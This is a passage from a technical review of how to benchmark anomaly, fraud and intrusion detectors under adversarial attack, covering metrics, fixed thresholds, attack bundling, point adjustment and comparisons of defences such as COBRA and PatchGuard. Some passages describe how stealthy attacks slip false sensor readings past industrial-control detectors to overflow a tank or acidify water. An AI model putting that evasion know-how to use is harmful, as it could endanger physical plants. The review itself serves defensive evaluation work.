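| Dataset and measure | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Adaptive attack |
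|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, AUROC | 97.7 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 67.1 |
| MVTec AD, PRO | 91.9 | 72.5 | 64.4 | 64.9 |
| VisA, AUROC | 89.5 | 73.3 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| VisA, PRO | 91.3 | 81.7 | 72.1 | 79.1 |
| MPDD, AUROC | 76.3 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 55.4 |
| MPDD, PRO | 84.4 | 57.3 | 59.2 | 52.1 |

The study describes FGSM as the weakest attack in every setting, but on MPDD, FGSM lowers PRO to 57.3 while PGD lowers it only to 59.2. This fails the second check, since PGD could have produced the same images as FGSM. The difference may be due to chance, as the PGD result has a standard deviation of 6.4 across three seeds. It may also come from the attack's objective, which averages over all defective patches and so concentrates on large regions, whereas PRO gives each defective region equal weight. Comparing the two attacks image by image, with the same seeds, would help identify the cause.

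The adaptive attack has a bigger problem, which is that it does less damage than ordinary PGD in three of the six rows despite having more information. For PRO on VisA, the difference is seven points. Ten random shifts may be too few for a reliable average, or the approximation may point in the wrong direction. The study's conclusion that the adaptive test rules out gradient masking is too strong for VisA, where the adaptive attack is weaker than ordinary PGD.

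The study also leaves out AutoAttack, on the grounds that it would need the same substitute network and so add nothing to the comparison. That holds for AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks but not for Square, which could attack the detector's real score without a substitute. Square would therefore be a useful test of whether the substitute gave PGD misleading gradients.

Until someone runs these tests, the lowest figure in each row is the best available estimate. For AUROC on MVTec AD, that is 67.1, while the study's main comparison uses 76.2.

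### One fraud detector, two very different scores

The gap in *FraudBench* is much larger. Zeng and colleagues attacked XGBoost with Square and HopSkipJump on three datasets. The table compares the resulting PR-AUC with its chance level, which is the share of positive cases.

| Dataset | Share of positives | Square | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 0.0017 | 0.774 | 0.002 |
| Online fraud (IEEE-CIS) | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.060 (two seeds) |
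| Lending Club | 0.20 | 0.179 | 0.185 (one seed) |

On the card-fraud data, Square changed an average of only 0.7 of the detector's predictions per run, while HopSkipJump reduced the detector's ranking to roughly chance. This comparison may not be fair, because Zeng and colleagues ran Square with ε = 0.1 but state no ε for HopSkipJump, so the two attacks may have had different budgets.

The other datasets provide only weak evidence. An unlimited HopSkipJump attack that succeeded on every record would leave every positive case ranked below every negative one. On Lending Club, this would give a PR-AUC of about 0.107, well below the reported 0.185. Something therefore seems to have restricted the attack there, but it could have been the number of queries rather than ε.

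If HopSkipJump stayed within 0.1, Square failed badly and XGBoost's robust score on card fraud is at most 0.002. Square may have failed because it mostly tries changes of the full ε, which can miss the narrow ranges where a tree's output drops. If HopSkipJump made larger changes, the two scores measure robustness to changes of different sizes, and 0.774 remains an untested upper bound.

The evaluator could resolve this by calculating the largest change to any feature in each saved record and rejecting the evasion if that change exceeds 0.1. A threshold-aware search at the same ε would then test XGBoost without relying on either attack. The test set contains only about ten frauds per seed, so even an exact search on every fraud should be feasible.

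## Scoring detectors under attack

The choice of score can make the same damage look slight or severe. A made-up detector shows how. Its anomaly scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 for normal inputs and mean 3 for anomalies, both with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 2.33, which 1% of normal inputs exceed. If n is the mean score of normal inputs, m the mean score of anomalies, and Φ the standard normal distribution function, then

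AUROC = Φ((m − n)/√2) and detection rate = Φ(m − 2.33)

The table shows what happens when an attack shifts the scores and the threshold stays where it is.

| Attack | AUROC | Anomalies detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 75% | 1% |
| Lowers anomalies by 1 | 0.921 | 37% | 1% |
| Lowers anomalies by 2 | 0.760 | 9% | 1% |
| Lowers anomalies by 1, raises normal inputs by 1 | 0.760 | 37% | 9% |
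| Lowers anomalies by 2, raises normal inputs by 2 | 0.240 | 9% | 37% |

Lowering the anomalies' scores by 1 halves the detection rate but lowers AUROC by only six points. AUROC depends only on the distance between the normal and anomalous scores, so it can't show which group moved. A value of 0.760 can mean the detector misses 91% of anomalies, or that it misses 63% and raises nine times as many false alarms as before.

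AUROC can also fall below 0.5, the value for random scoring. In the last row, the attack has pushed the scores of most anomalies below those of most normal inputs, and a stronger attack could bring AUROC to zero. Reversing the scores would not solve this, because it would give an AUROC of 0.760 on these altered inputs but 0.017 on unaltered ones, and an attacker who knew about the reversal would push the scores the other way. An attack that alters only anomalies has to lower their scores by more than 3 to bring AUROC below 0.5.

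### Which number to report

The network tests by Zaro show why the detection rate at a declared false-positive rate is a better main score than AUROC for a detector with a known operator. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on port scans that were absent from its training data, but detected only 10% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. Under the bell curves above, that AUROC would correspond to a detection rate of about 49%. Real benign traffic contains many odd but harmless flows, and most of the port scans scored below the oddest 1% of benign flows.

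A ranking measure can also fall when no decision changes. On the card-fraud data, Zeng and colleagues report that an attack lowered their neural network's PR-AUC from 0.683 to 0.598 without changing any predictions. The standard deviations across three seeds were 0.189 and 0.262, so the fall may be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues recommend publishing the clean and robust PR-AUC together with the share of altered records that are valid and the number of those valid records that change a prediction.

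If different operators would accept different false-positive rates, the benchmark can report detection rates at several of them. When the attack lowers anomaly scores by 1, the made-up detector's detection rate falls from 91% to 64% at a false-positive rate of 5%, from 75% to 37% at 1%, and from 46% to 14% at 0.1%. The same attack removes a larger share of detections at a stricter threshold, so a robust detection rate can't be interpreted without its false-positive rate. AUROC and PR-AUC are useful secondary scores because they show whether a different threshold could recover some of the loss.

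### Keep the threshold fixed

The benchmark should set the threshold once, on unaltered normal inputs that it doesn't use for training or testing. Zaro uses the 99th percentile of the scores of 20,000 benign flows, which targets a 1% false-positive rate. On test flows from the same period, the measured rates were within 0.1 percentage points of that target. Chebolu and colleagues used the 95th percentile of validation scores, which should give a 5% false-positive rate, but measured 3.18% on test data. Because the two rates can differ, a benchmark should publish the measured rate as well as the target.

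Many papers choose the threshold after seeing the test results. For example, *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) tries every possible threshold and reports the highest F1 score. On clean data, this keeps a badly chosen threshold from affecting the comparison. Under attack, it lets the defender use the correct labels to choose a new threshold for each attack.

Suppose the made-up test set has equal numbers of normal inputs and anomalies, and the attack lowers anomaly scores by 1. With the threshold fixed at 2.33, F1 falls from 0.85 to 0.54. Retuning the threshold to about 0.8 makes 21% of normal inputs raise an alarm, but it also brings F1 back to 0.84, so F1 alone would show almost no effect from the attack.

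Retuning the threshold on altered normal inputs can hide false alarms too. If the attack also raises normal scores by 1, the false-positive rate climbs to 9%. An evaluator who restores it to 1% has to raise the threshold to 3.33, which removes the extra false alarms from the results and lowers detection of the altered anomalies from 37% to 9%. These retuned rates don't describe the detector that the operator had installed, which still uses the original threshold.

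Some real detectors recalibrate themselves on recent data. The benchmark should treat this recalibration as part of the system and run it, without labels, on the inputs the detector would actually receive. It should also let the attacker exploit the recalibration, for instance by raising normal scores for a week before the real attack.

### Keep normal inputs in the test set

Some evaluations score intrusion detectors only on altered attacks. The test set contains no normal inputs, so no alarm can be false and precision is always 1. A detector that flags every input therefore has perfect precision, recall and F1, and appears impossible to evade.

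*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* tests detectors on 15,000 altered attack flows and 15,000 unaltered benign ones. The false-positive rate was 0.6% for XGBoost and 0.8% for RoBERTa, a language model that reads each flow as text. These rates stayed the same at every attack strength because the attack alters only malicious traffic. RoBERTa's high detection rate under attack therefore did not come from flagging everything.

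The same paper shows what an attacks-only test could have hidden. Both models were trained on one network and tested on another, with 50,000 flows of each class.

| Model | Attacks detected | False-positive rate | F1 | F1 on the attacks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 87.1% | 27.5% | 0.812 | 0.93 |
| RoBERTa | 87.1% | 77.6% | 0.658 | 0.93 |

The last column, calculated from the detection rates, makes the two models look equally good. Even the F1 on both classes overstates RoBERTa's performance, because a detector that always raised an alarm would score 0.667 on this test set.

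Adding normal inputs makes precision measurable, but the result depends on the ratio of normal inputs to anomalies. At its fixed threshold and with no attack, the made-up detector has a precision of 99% when half the inputs are anomalies and 7% when one in a thousand is. A benchmark can test on a balanced sample, then use the detection rate and false-positive rate to calculate precision for a realistic share of anomalies.

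The number of altered inputs can also be misleading. The attack in the *Stress Test* moves each flow part of the way towards the average benign flow, leaving a few features such as the protocol unchanged. At full strength, all 15,000 altered flows become identical in the 23 features that the attack may change. XGBoost scored an F1 of 0 there and RoBERTa 0.996, but each score reflects a single decision repeated 15,000 times, so the paper draws no conclusion from that setting. Counting the distinct altered inputs is an easy way to detect this problem.

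### The worst case for each input

A benchmark that runs several attacks has to combine their results. Many papers calculate the detection rate under each attack and report the lowest, which measures performance against an attacker who uses the same attack on every anomaly. An attacker with a private copy of the detector can use whichever attack works on each anomaly, so a benchmark should calculate the detection rate, like AUROC, from the worst result for each input.

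Let dₐ(i) be 1 if the detector still raises an alarm on anomaly i after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. For N anomalies, the two scores are

worst attack's average = minₐ (1/N) Σᵢ dₐ(i)

worst case per input = (1/N) Σᵢ minₐ dₐ(i)

The detection rate under the worst attack for each input can never be higher than the rate under the single worst attack, and it can be much lower. Suppose one attack lowers the scores of half the made-up anomalies by 2 and fails on the rest, while a second attack lowers only the other half's scores by the same amount. Each attack alone leaves a detection rate of about 42%, the average of 75% where it fails and 9% where it succeeds. Taking the worst case for each anomaly gives 9%.

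Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this method attack bundling and describes an extreme case in which each of n attacks fools a model on a different one of n inputs. The model's error rate is then 1/n under the worst single attack but 100% under the bundle. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that the two scores are often close in practice, but still recommends using the worst case per input because this avoids unhelpful findings, such as one defence being better against attack X and another against attack Y.

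The minimum should include the unaltered anomaly and any smaller change within the budget. In the *Stress Test*, XGBoost's F1 was 0.619 when the attack moved flows 20% of the way to the benign average and 0.820 at 40%, so its robust score for the 40% budget is at most 0.619. *Adversarial Frontiers* uses a pool of minimum-norm attacks to find the worst case along the whole curve of robustness against ε.

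Bundling requires running every attack on the same inputs and saving each attack's outcome on each input. It also assumes the attacker can test several attempts before committing to one. A black-box track against a live detector should therefore either count the extra queries or use one attack chosen in advance. Goodfellow adds that results for individual attacks are worth publishing separately to help diagnose gradient masking.

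### Point adjustment in time series

In a time series, an anomaly usually lasts for many steps, and one alarm may be enough to prompt an operator to investigate. Researchers therefore often use point adjustment, which counts every step of an anomalous segment as detected if the detector raises an alarm at any step in it. *Contextual and Seasonal LSTMs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) illustrates the effect with an example of ten time steps, where 1 marks an anomaly or an alarm. The F1 scores are calculated from the example.

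| | Ten time steps | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| True anomalies | 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 | |
| Alarms | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 | 0.67 |
| After point adjustment | 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 | 0.93 |
| Adjusted only if the first alarm is early | 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0.55 |

Point adjustment greatly inflates scores when anomalous segments are long. A detector that raises alarms at random in 1% of steps has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of raising at least one during a 300-step anomaly. If such anomalies make up 5% of the data, point adjustment lifts its F1 from 0.02 to 0.89. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) found that random anomaly scores can match the best published detectors under this rule, and *Did We Actually Fix It?* later measured an F1 of 0.891 for random scores on synthetic data. Both *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* and *Contextual and Seasonal LSTMs* still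 use point adjustment, along with stricter metrics that limit the detection delay.

Point adjustment can hide a detector's complete failure under attack. The next table applies the made-up detector to every step of a 300-step anomaly and assumes that scores at different steps are independent. Real scores usually rise and fall together, so random alarms have fewer separate chances to occur.

| Anomaly scores lowered by | Steps detected | Chance that the segment counts as found | Average wait for an alarm |
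|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 100% | 1.3 steps |
| 1 | 37% | 100% | 2.7 steps |
| 2 | 9% | 100% | 11 steps |
| 3 | 1% | 95% | 100 steps |
| 4 | 0.04% | 12% | 2,300 steps |

When the attack lowers the scores by 3, the detector can't distinguish the anomaly from normal operation, yet its point-adjusted recall is still 95%. The attacker could lower that figure much further only by making the anomaly look more normal than normal data.

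### Alternatives for time series

One fix is to count a segment as found only if the detector flags at least K% of its steps. This excludes random alarms, but the result changes abruptly when the flagged share crosses K%. When the attack lowers scores by 1, the made-up detector flags about 37% of the steps, so it would almost always find the segment with K at 20 and almost never with K at 50. A benchmark that uses this rule should report results for at least two values of K.

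*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes another variant, which gives credit only for the steps after the first correct alarm. This rewards early detection, but a detector that raises alarms at random in 1% of steps would still get credit for about 69% of a 300-step anomaly.

A limit on the delay works better if it is short, because random alarms often meet a long one. *Contextual and Seasonal LSTMs* allows a delay of 7 steps on one dataset and 150 on another. A detector that raises alarms at random in 1% of steps would meet the 7-step limit about 7% of the time and the 150-step limit about 78% of the time.

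Before choosing a measure, a builder should check what value it gives random scores, because a detector that an attack has completely blinded will get about the same value. *Did We Actually Fix It?* reports these values for the 250 series of the UCR archive. VUS-ROC and VUS-PR are versions of AUROC and PR-AUC that give some credit for alarms close to an anomaly.

| Measure | Median score of one random run |
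|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 0.68 |
| VUS-ROC | 0.60 |
| AUROC | 0.50 |
| Point-adjusted F1 with K = 20 | 0.05 |
| Point-adjusted F1 with K = 50 | 0.02 |
| VUS-PR | 0.009 |

A detector can score an affiliation-F1 of 0.7 under attack even when it has failed completely. VUS-PR is a better choice for a threshold-free score, although its chance level rises with the share of anomalous steps. That share is unusually low in this archive, with a median of 0.34%.

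Detection delay in seconds is easier for an operator to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares three detectors on one slow manipulation of a water level in the SWaT data. The proposed detector raised an alarm after 43.5 seconds, and two neural networks did so after 88.0 and 112.5 seconds. Such delays mean little without a false-alarm rate. SWaT has one reading per second, so a detector that flagged 1% of readings at random would raise its first alarm after about 100 seconds on average, sooner than the slower neural network.

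Missed anomalies have no detection delay, and leaving them out of the average can make an attack appear to improve the detector. If a detector finds three faults after 5, 10 and 300 seconds, and an attack then hides the third, the average delay over detected faults falls from 105 seconds to 7.5. It is safer to report the share of all anomalies found within, say, 10, 60 and 300 seconds, using the fixed threshold.

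### Damage without an alarm

An attacker who knows the detector can adjust the attack until it never raises an alarm, so the detection rate is zero for any detector at any threshold. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) argue in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* that it is more useful to measure how much harm the attacker can do while staying undetected. They score a detector on the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time and on the average time between false alarms.

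A detector might predict a tank's level each second from the previous reading and the flow of water, and raise an alarm if a reading differs from the prediction by more than 1 cm. An attacker who wants the tank to overflow can report a level 1 cm below the prediction every second. Each false reading becomes the basis for the next prediction, so after a minute the reported level is 60 cm too low.

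A detector with a memory limits this. The CUSUM test adds up the prediction errors r, minus a small allowance δ at each step:

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. With δ = 0.1 cm and τ = 2 cm, the attacker can gain 2.1 cm in the first second but only 0.1 cm in each later one, for a total of 8 cm after a minute. A fair comparison of the two tests would use thresholds that give the same time between false alarms.

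Urbina and colleagues tried this on a physical water-treatment testbed. In early trials, a linear model of the plant combined with CUSUM caught every attack they launched. They then designed attacks to stay below the detector's threshold. With a linear model, the attacker could push the water's pH below 5, acidic enough to damage the plant's membranes, in less than three minutes. With the best nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes. No model prevented the damage, but the extra time could matter to an operator.

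In another experiment, the attacker tried to overflow a tank, which required an error of 0.3 m in the reported level. CUSUM prevented this with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms, while the test without memory prevented it only at thresholds that caused many false alarms. The 170-minute average is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation. A benchmark can combine recordings from real plants with simulations. Urbina and colleagues consider the recordings best for measuring false alarms and the simulations best for measuring damage, since attacking a simulation can't break real equipment.

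The benchmark also has to define "undetected". *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes attacks that raise no alarms from attacks that raise them only as often as normal operation does. Lowering the made-up detector's anomaly scores by 3 is an attack of the second kind, because alarms continue at 1% of steps and the operator can't detect the attack from their frequency. Counting the second kind as undetected gives the attacker more freedom, so the damage will be greater.

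For detectors learned from data, Chebolu and colleagues calculate a related score, the visibility margin, for an attacker who wants to mislead a second model. It is the smallest change in the detector's output per unit of harm to the second model, calculated from the gradients of both. For one pair of channels on the hydraulic rig, the margin varied by a factor of more than 400 depending on which part's condition the second model was predicting. The calculation holds only for small changes, so a low margin doesn't prove that an attack will work, but it helps to decide what to test. Among 680 combinations of channels and tasks, 94 had a confirmed failure. Checking ten combinations in order of margin found a median of four failures, compared with none in random order. Ranking by the second model's gradient alone also found four, so including the detector's gradient did not improve the search.

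### Robustness and unseen attacks

A high robust score does not show that a detector will also catch new kinds of attack. Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and included real unseen attacks only to check whether this worked. It did not, and that failure became the subject of the study.

Zaro trained four detectors on the cleaned CIC-IDS2017 traffic and tested each in two ways. In the robustness test, the detectors had seen every attack family in training, and several adversarial attacks altered the test flows with ε up to 0.2. The score is the lowest detection rate under any of these adversarial attacks. In the novelty test, Zaro removed one attack family from the training data, retrained the detector, reset its threshold on benign traffic, and measured how many flows of the missing family it caught. Zaro repeated this for all six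 families and ran both tests with five random seeds at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Attack flows detected | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, altered | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Unseen families, average of six | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| Unseen denial of service, one machine | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Unseen denial of service, many machines | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
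| Unseen port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Unseen password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.3% |

An altered flow stays close to the attack it came from, while a new family may have very different features. All four detectors caught the unseen denial-of-service attacks from many machines, probably because the training data still included similar attacks from one machine. When the single-machine attacks were the unseen ones and the many-machine attacks were in the training data, the two neural networks did not catch them.

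Robustness was also a poor guide to which detector to choose. The tree models scored higher than the neural networks on both measures, but XGBoost caught about half as many unseen attacks as random forest despite being equally robust. With only four detectors, the rank correlation of 0.60 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Results also varied greatly between seeds. Random forest caught over 80% of unseen port scans with two seeds and about 25% with the other three, so a single run could have suggested either that it catches most of them or that it misses most of them.

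Zaro checked whether the study's measurement method caused the gap. An exact search confirmed that the tree models were robust within the attack budget. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, under other changes to the method.

| Version of the test | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 23.5 | 59.5 | 65.0 | 71.8 |
| Altered flows repaired to keep their features consistent | 23.6 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
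| Robustness averaged over families | 23.4 | 59.2 | 58.9 | 65.6 |
| Unseen families weighted by number of flows | 14.5 | 29.6 | 53.8 | 57.5 |
| Training on earlier traffic, testing on later | 28.9 | 61.0 | 62.1 | not run |
| Second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 16.5 | 28.1 | 67.9 | not run |

The gap remains in every version, though its size depends on the dataset and on how the average treats small families. Two unsupervised detectors trained only on benign traffic caught few of the attacks, 10.5% for an isolation forest and 4.6% for an autoencoder. Tree-model variants designed to flag unfamiliar inputs caught more, 67.0% with random forest and 52.7% with XGBoost, but this is still far below their robust scores. Blends of two known attack families were no better as a substitute for new attacks, since the tree models caught over 93% of the blends.

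The neural networks' robust scores may be too high, because they come from heuristic attacks and use the average result under the single most effective attack rather than the worst result for each flow. The gap between these scores and the detection rates for unseen attack families also depends on the chosen budget. At ε = 0.5, one attack cut the convolutional network's detection rate to 18.7%, below its 25.8% for unseen families, so robustness doesn't always exceed detection of new attacks. A benchmark should report the two separately because they are different properties.

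The results come from two network datasets and moderately sized models, so they may not hold for industrial plants, payments or images. The averages also include botnet and web attacks, which had few test flows. Testing on unseen attack families takes only a few extra training runs, and benchmark builders in other fields could do the same by leaving one type of fault or fraud out of training at a time. Zaro did not test any defences, so it is unknown whether training on altered attacks would help a detector recognise new ones.

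## Comparing defences under the same settings

Most defences for detectors rely on adversarial training, in which the model learns to score attacked training inputs correctly. Papers proposing these defences usually report large gains, but part of a gain can come from a smaller ε, a weaker attack, or comparison with methods that had no adversarial training. On the MVTec AD inspection images, COBRA's main AUROC under attack is 75.1% and PatchGuard's is 71.1%, but PatchGuard leads by five points when both use the same ε in training and testing.

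### Four recent defences

COBRA, by Mirzaei and colleagues, makes artificial anomalies by distorting normal images, for example by rotating them or pasting part of an image elsewhere. It trains a network to keep each image far from its distorted version, even under attack. PatchGuard, by Nafez and colleagues, distorts only a small region of each image. It trains a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another, to score every patch.

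Nafez and colleagues built FrameShield for surveillance video, where the training labels show only whether a video contains an anomaly. ARTA, by Hojjati and Armanfard, is a time-series detector trained against a second network.

| Setting | COBRA | PatchGuard | FrameShield | ARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Images, apparently 224 × 224 | Images, 224 × 224 | Video frames, 224 × 224, in groups of 16 | Windows of sensor readings |
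| Test attack | PGD, 1,000 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Increasing noise |
| Norm and test ε | L∞, 2/255 (4/255 for small images) | L∞, 8/255 | L∞, 0.5/255 | No ε |
| Attack goal | Hide defects and cause false alarms | The same, patch by patch | The same, frame by frame | None |
| Anomalies in training | Distorted normal images | Distorted regions of normal images | Real anomalous videos and distorted normal ones | None |
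| Pretrained parts | None | A network that locates the object to distort | The video encoder and a network that locates objects | None |
| Rivals | Ordinary detectors and four earlier robust ones | Ordinary detectors, six of them also retrained adversarially, and three earlier robust ones | Ordinary detectors, four of them also retrained adversarially | Classical and deep detectors |

Only COBRA and PatchGuard are comparable. FrameShield performs a different task, learns from real anomalies and is tested at an ε one-sixteenth the size of PatchGuard's. ARTA is tested without an attacker.

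The size of ARTA's training attack is also unclear. Its second network produces a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for each time step, and the altered window is

X̃ = X · M + B · (1 − M)

where X is the original window and B is each sensor's average. A value of 1 keeps the reading and 0 replaces it. Hojjati and Armanfard want small, localised changes, so they add a penalty proportional to the sum of M. But in a window of ten steps, a mask that replaces two steps has a sum of 8, and one that replaces eight has a sum of 2. As printed, the penalty therefore favours larger changes. The code may apply it to 1 − M instead, and a benchmark would need to check this before describing what ARTA had trained against.

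They also prove that if each reading changes by at most ε, the score of a masked window changes by at most a constant times ε times the sum of the entries in the mask M. The deployed detector doesn't use the mask, which is the same as setting every entry to 1. The bound then grows with the window length, so training with a sparse mask doesn't tighten the guarantee for the deployed detector.

### COBRA and PatchGuard on the same images

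PatchGuard does not include COBRA in its comparison, but the two papers report enough results to compare the detectors at three values of ε. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Test ε | COBRA, MVTec AD | PatchGuard, MVTec AD | COBRA, VisA | PatchGuard, VisA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 75.1 | 80.3 | 73.8 | 77.8 |
| 4/255 | 56.1 | 74.2 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| 8/255 | 34.2 | 71.1 | 30.7 | 74.3 |

PatchGuard's lead over COBRA on MVTec AD grows from 5 points to 37, but only the first row may be a fair comparison. Nafez and colleagues retrained PatchGuard for each row with the same ε as in the test, while COBRA's training ε stayed at 2/255. Even that value is uncertain, because Mirzaei and colleagues give COBRA's training ε for these images as 2/255 in one place and 4/255 in another.

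Both averages include results that fail the basic checks on an attack. COBRA's score on carpets rises under attack, as shown earlier, and PatchGuard's rises from 71.8% to 79.6% on capsules and from 55.4% to 56.6% on screws. Capping each attacked score at the clean score lowers COBRA's average at 2/255 from 75.1% to 73.5% and PatchGuard's at 8/255 from 71.1% to 70.5%.

PatchGuard's attack may also be weaker than COBRA's. It tries to make every defective patch look sound and every sound patch look defective, but PatchGuard scores an image by the average of its five highest patch scores. In a defective image with 256 patches, the attack could hide the defect completely and still leave the image with a high score because it made some sound patches look defective. An attacker who wants the image to pass would lower every patch score. Nafez and colleagues report that PatchGuard also resists a variant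 that leaves the sound patches of defective images alone, but they give no figures. A new benchmark should attack both detectors' image scores directly.

### Baselines need adversarial training too

Mirzaei and colleagues also tested older detectors with Adaptive AutoAttack, a faster variant of AutoAttack that learns good starting directions from earlier successful attacks. The table gives AUROC in percent. Of the older detectors, the last three were designed to resist attacks.

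| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSVDD | 16.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 48.1 | 4.3 | 12.4 |
| CSI | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| DN2 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| PANDA | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 9.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| MSAD | 0.7 | 10.7 | 14.1 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Transformaly | 2.4 | 7.3 | 11.6 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| PatchCore | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
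| PrincipaLS | 29.6 | 24.6 | 77.3 | 67.5 | 8.9 | 23.8 |
| OCSDF | 26.9 | 19.8 | 66.2 | 59.6 | 6.1 | 20.6 |
| APAE | 2.0 | 0.9 | 28.6 | 12.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Under the same attack, COBRA scores 60.7% on CIFAR-10 and 50.1% on CIFAR-100. It is unclear which version of the attack these figures refer to, because the section heading names Adaptive AutoAttack but the table's caption names plain AutoAttack. COBRA's ImageNet result under the adaptive version is also inconsistent, at 61.8% in one table and 54.7% in another. DeepSVDD scores 48.1% on Fashion-MNIST but only 7.9% under PGD, so the higher figure isn't a sign of robustness.

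The seven ordinary detectors clearly can't withstand the attack, but the table doesn't show that COBRA does better because of its design. When Mirzaei and colleagues trained COBRA without adversarial training, its AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 was 1.7%, much like that of the ordinary detectors. A more useful comparison keeps the adversarial training and changes one part of the design. With a standard contrastive loss in place of COBRA's, the average AUROC under attack over four datasets was 60.8%, compared with 71.0% for the full method. COBRA's loss therefore adds about ten points, far less than the gap between COBRA and most rows of the table.

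Nafez and colleagues went further with PatchGuard and retrained six ordinary detectors adversarially. The table gives AUROC on MVTec AD, with PGD at 8/255.

| Detector | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1 | 3.9 | 92.3 | 14.3 |
| ReContrast | 99.5 | 0.0 | 93.8 | 5.1 |
| SimpleNet | 99.6 | 2.3 | 91.1 | 18.1 |
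| GeneralAD | 99.2 | 13.7 | 84.6 | 24.7 |
| DRAEM | 98.0 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 19.2 |
| GLASS | 99.9 | 6.7 | 84.2 | 26.7 |
| PatchGuard | 94.7 | 12.9 | 88.1 | 71.1 |

Retraining reduces PatchGuard's lead over the best rival from 57 points to 44, so the main conclusion holds. The retrained rivals still aren't useful, because all six have a lower AUROC under attack than the 50% a detector would get by giving every image the same score.

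The detectors were also retrained to different extents. PatchCore only received an adversarially trained feature network, while DRAEM and GLASS trained on attacked images. Nafez and colleagues tried several approaches for some detectors and kept the best, which is good practice. But PatchCore, ReContrast, SimpleNet and GeneralAD don't create artificial anomalies at the image level, so they had no anomalous images to attack during training.

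Changing one part of PatchGuard at a time shows where its advantage comes from. Its AUROC under attack falls from 71.1% to 62.0% when its artificial anomalies are made by GLASS's method instead of its own. It falls to 60.7% without the loss term that spreads each patch's attention over more of the image, and to 27.6% when ResNet-50, a conventional convolutional network, replaces the transformer. The last result may overstate the transformer's value, because the ResNet version scores each patch separately and can't use the rest of the image.

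FrameShield's results show that the same training procedure can still be unfair to some rivals. Nafez and colleagues retrained four video detectors with the procedure they used for FrameShield. On the ShanghaiTech surveillance videos, the four had AUROCs of 15–18% under attack, compared with 87.1% for FrameShield. Two of them keep their feature network frozen, so the part most vulnerable to the attack never learned to resist it. The other two learn from the highest-scoring segment of each video:

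video score = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₘ)

The gradient of a maximum reaches only the segment with the highest score, so the training attack changes one segment while the test attack changes all of them. When Nafez and colleagues adversarially trained FrameShield's own first-stage network through the maximum, its AUROC under attack was 37.1%, 50 points below the full method. A benchmark should train each baseline with an attack that reaches the whole input, unfreeze its feature network where possible, and also report the ordinary version.

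### Six attacks on one chemical plant

Pozdnyakov and colleagues avoid several of these problems by testing all their defences on the same plant data, with the same networks, attacks and values of ε. They compared five known defences and a combination of two:

- Adversarial training adds an equal number of PGD-attacked windows, with ε varying up to 0.3.
- An autoencoder reconstructs each window before the classifier sees it.
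- Rounding restricts each reading to 32 levels.
- Gradient regularisation penalises the network when a small step in the direction of the gradient changes its output.
- Distillation trains a second network on softened versions of the first one's class probabilities.
- The combination trains on FGSM examples with ε = 0.1 and rounds readings to 256 levels.

Two of the six attacks, DeepFool and C&W, search for a small change to the input that crosses the boundary between classes. DeepFool treats the boundary as a straight line at each step, while C&W solves an optimisation problem that balances the size of the change against its success. Pozdnyakov and colleagues limit the changes from both attacks to the chosen ε. The transfer attack runs FGSM on a substitute network trained on the target's inputs and outputs.

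The next table shows accuracy at ε = 0.15 for the simplest of the three networks, a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Defence | Random changes | FGSM | Transfer | PGD | DeepFool | C&W | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Adversarial training | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
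| Autoencoder | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
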